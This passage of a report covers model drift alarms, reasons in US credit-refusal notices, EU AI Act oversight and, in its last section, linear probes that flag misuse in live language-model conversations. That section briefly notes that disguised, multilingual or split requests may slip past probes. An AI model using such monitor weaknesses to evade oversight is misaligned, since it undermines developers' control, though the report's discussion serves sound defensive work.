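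But a simpler check, counting the model's predictions for each group, would probably have caught the problem without explanations or knowing who reoffended. False positives rose by 33 percentage points in the protected group while accuracy fell by only four, so the model must also have correctly identified many more of the people who did reoffend. It was therefore predicting reoffending far more often. If half of the group did not reoffend, the share it labelled as likely reoffenders rose by about 28 points.

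The attributions must have changed too, because they add up to the model's output. A small rise in many people's scores can push those people over the threshold for a positive prediction while barely changing the list of top features. The study is therefore stronger evidence against comparing short lists of features than against Shapley values in general.

Zafar and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off if any one of several signals changes. The signals include TreeSHAP's top features, the top features of a small decision tree trained to imitate the model, how well a classifier can tell new data from old, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. The alarm went off in all 22 runs, but every run contained drift, so the experiments couldn't measure false alarms. The researchers accept that too many false alarms could tire the people who receive them. In one run on a German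 credit dataset, the alarm went off even though the random forest separated good and bad risks equally well before and after the change (an AUC of 0.757 both times).

The tree trained to imitate the model was more sensitive to drift than the other explanation method. But small trees can change a lot when trained on a different sample of the same data. Comparing trees trained on two samples with no drift between them would show how much of the reaction was due to chance.

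Attributions may be more useful for finding the cause after another monitor has raised an alarm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes an emergency-department model trained on pre-COVID-19 data. Its performance fell during the pandemic, and its SHAP values showed that the importance of respiratory features had changed, which gave the hospital a sensible place to start investigating. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly uses SHAP to identify why a supply-chain forecasting model has drifted and to choose how to repair it.

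### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant why. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which applicants should benefit from learning, for example, that they haven't lived in the area long enough or already have too much debt.

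In its official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

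A model may have hundreds of inputs, so the lender needs a way to choose a few. One option is to compute Shapley values and report the features that lowered the score most, but the result depends on what the lender uses as a baseline. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $b_i$ the baseline value.

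Suppose the model adds 3 points for each year at the same address and subtracts half a point for each percentage point of available credit in use. An applicant has lived at one address for 2 years and uses 60% of the available credit. The average applicant has 5 years and uses 70%, so against that baseline the applicant loses 9 points for residence and gains 5 for credit use. The average approved applicant has 6 years and uses 30%, so against that baseline the applicant loses 12 points for residence and 15 for credit use. The main reason for refusal is therefore length of residence with the first baseline and credit use with the second.

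The model scored both factors, so checking that the notice lists real factors won't show which baseline to use. The approved applicant is arguably the better comparison for someone who wants to know why they were not approved. Even with the same baseline, different attribution methods can rank the factors differently.

### The legal position in 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusal notices for lending decisions based on complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, but the circular was only guidance, and the duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. This report needs confirmation from the bureau because the new circular's number and subject are so similar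 to those of the withdrawn one.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", which allowed people to challenge a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender did not intend the harm. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, explains that a discrimination claim under the regulation now requires proof that the lender intentionally treated people differently.

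If a lending model drifted as the random forest did and began wrongly refusing far more people from one group, each of them could receive an accurate list of reasons, but no single notice would reveal the pattern. Even if someone found the pattern by comparing groups, it alone would no longer support a claim under Regulation B.

### What a refused applicant can check

Each applicant reads only their own notice, so reading these notices doesn't get harder as the number of decisions grows. Applicants also know facts the lender may not. Someone who has never missed a payment can see that "payment history" must be a mistake and ask the lender to correct the record.

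But the notice may be too brief to reveal an error in the lender's records. If the records wrongly say that an applicant moved two months ago and the notice says only "length of residence", the applicant has to guess or ask what the records contain.

An accurate reason also doesn't show that refusing the loan was right. If the model gives too much weight to length of residence, the notice will correctly name it as the reason. Finding out whether the decision was wrong would require knowing whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, and a refused applicant never gets the chance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes one way around this, which is to grant loans to a randomly selected group and see who repays. That would measure the model's mistakes directly, but the lender would lose money on some loans, and some borrowers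 would take on debts they couldn't repay.

The EU AI Act treats explaining a decision and supervising a system separately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Once Article 14 applies, it will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. The article refers to interpretation tools but sets no minimum accuracy for them. A heatmap on a chest X-ray could be such a tool, but when clinicians used a biased pneumonia model, seeing its heatmaps prevented only about a fifth of the loss in their accuracy.

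### Detectors for one concept

Developers of language models can search live conversations for a concept that they have chosen in advance, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A linear probe does this with a direction in the model's activations, much like a CAV. If $a$ is the list of activations in one layer, $w$ the direction and $b$ a constant, the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

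and raises an alarm if $s$ is above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a team at Google with adding probes to versions of its Gemini language model that are in public use.

A probe explains less than TCAV because it can detect that a conversation is about a cyberattack without showing whether this affected the model's answer. That is usually enough for preventing misuse, since the developer wants to catch the request however the model responds.

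Probes also need very little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. With 8,000 activations per token, a probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations, while a language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion to process the same token. Running a thousand probes on every token would add less than 0.01% to the model's computation.

The main advantage of choosing the concept in advance is that a developer can measure the probe's errors. Suppose people label 500 conversations that ask for help with an attack and 10,000 that don't. If the probe misses 25 of the first group and flags 10 of the second, its miss rate is 5% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1% (95% confidence interval about 0.05% to 0.18%). The developer can then adjust the threshold or decide that the probe isn't good enough.

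Nobody can run an equivalent test for an open question such as "Did the model rely on anything it shouldn't have?", because it would require examples of every kind of fault, including those nobody has thought of. The studies that planted hospital tags and stripes in training images could measure how often people missed those cues, but not how often they would miss others. A probe avoids this difficulty by answering a much narrower question, so it doesn't help with faults that nobody has built a probe for.

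If a model has 100 million harmless conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% still means 100,000 false alarms. People couldn't read them all, but a slower AI classifier could examine the flagged conversations first. If checking a conversation took as much computation as producing it, checking the flagged ones would add about 0.1% to the total computation, while checking every conversation this way would double it.

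The measured error rates apply only to conversations like the labelled ones. Real users may write in other languages, spread a request over many messages, or disguise it. A probe can also learn a spurious feature. If most of the attack examples contain computer code and most of the harmless ones don't, the probe may detect code instead of attacks. Adding harmless programming questions to the test would expose this mistake. After retraining the language model, the developer has to refit the probe, as with a CAV, and measure its error rates again.
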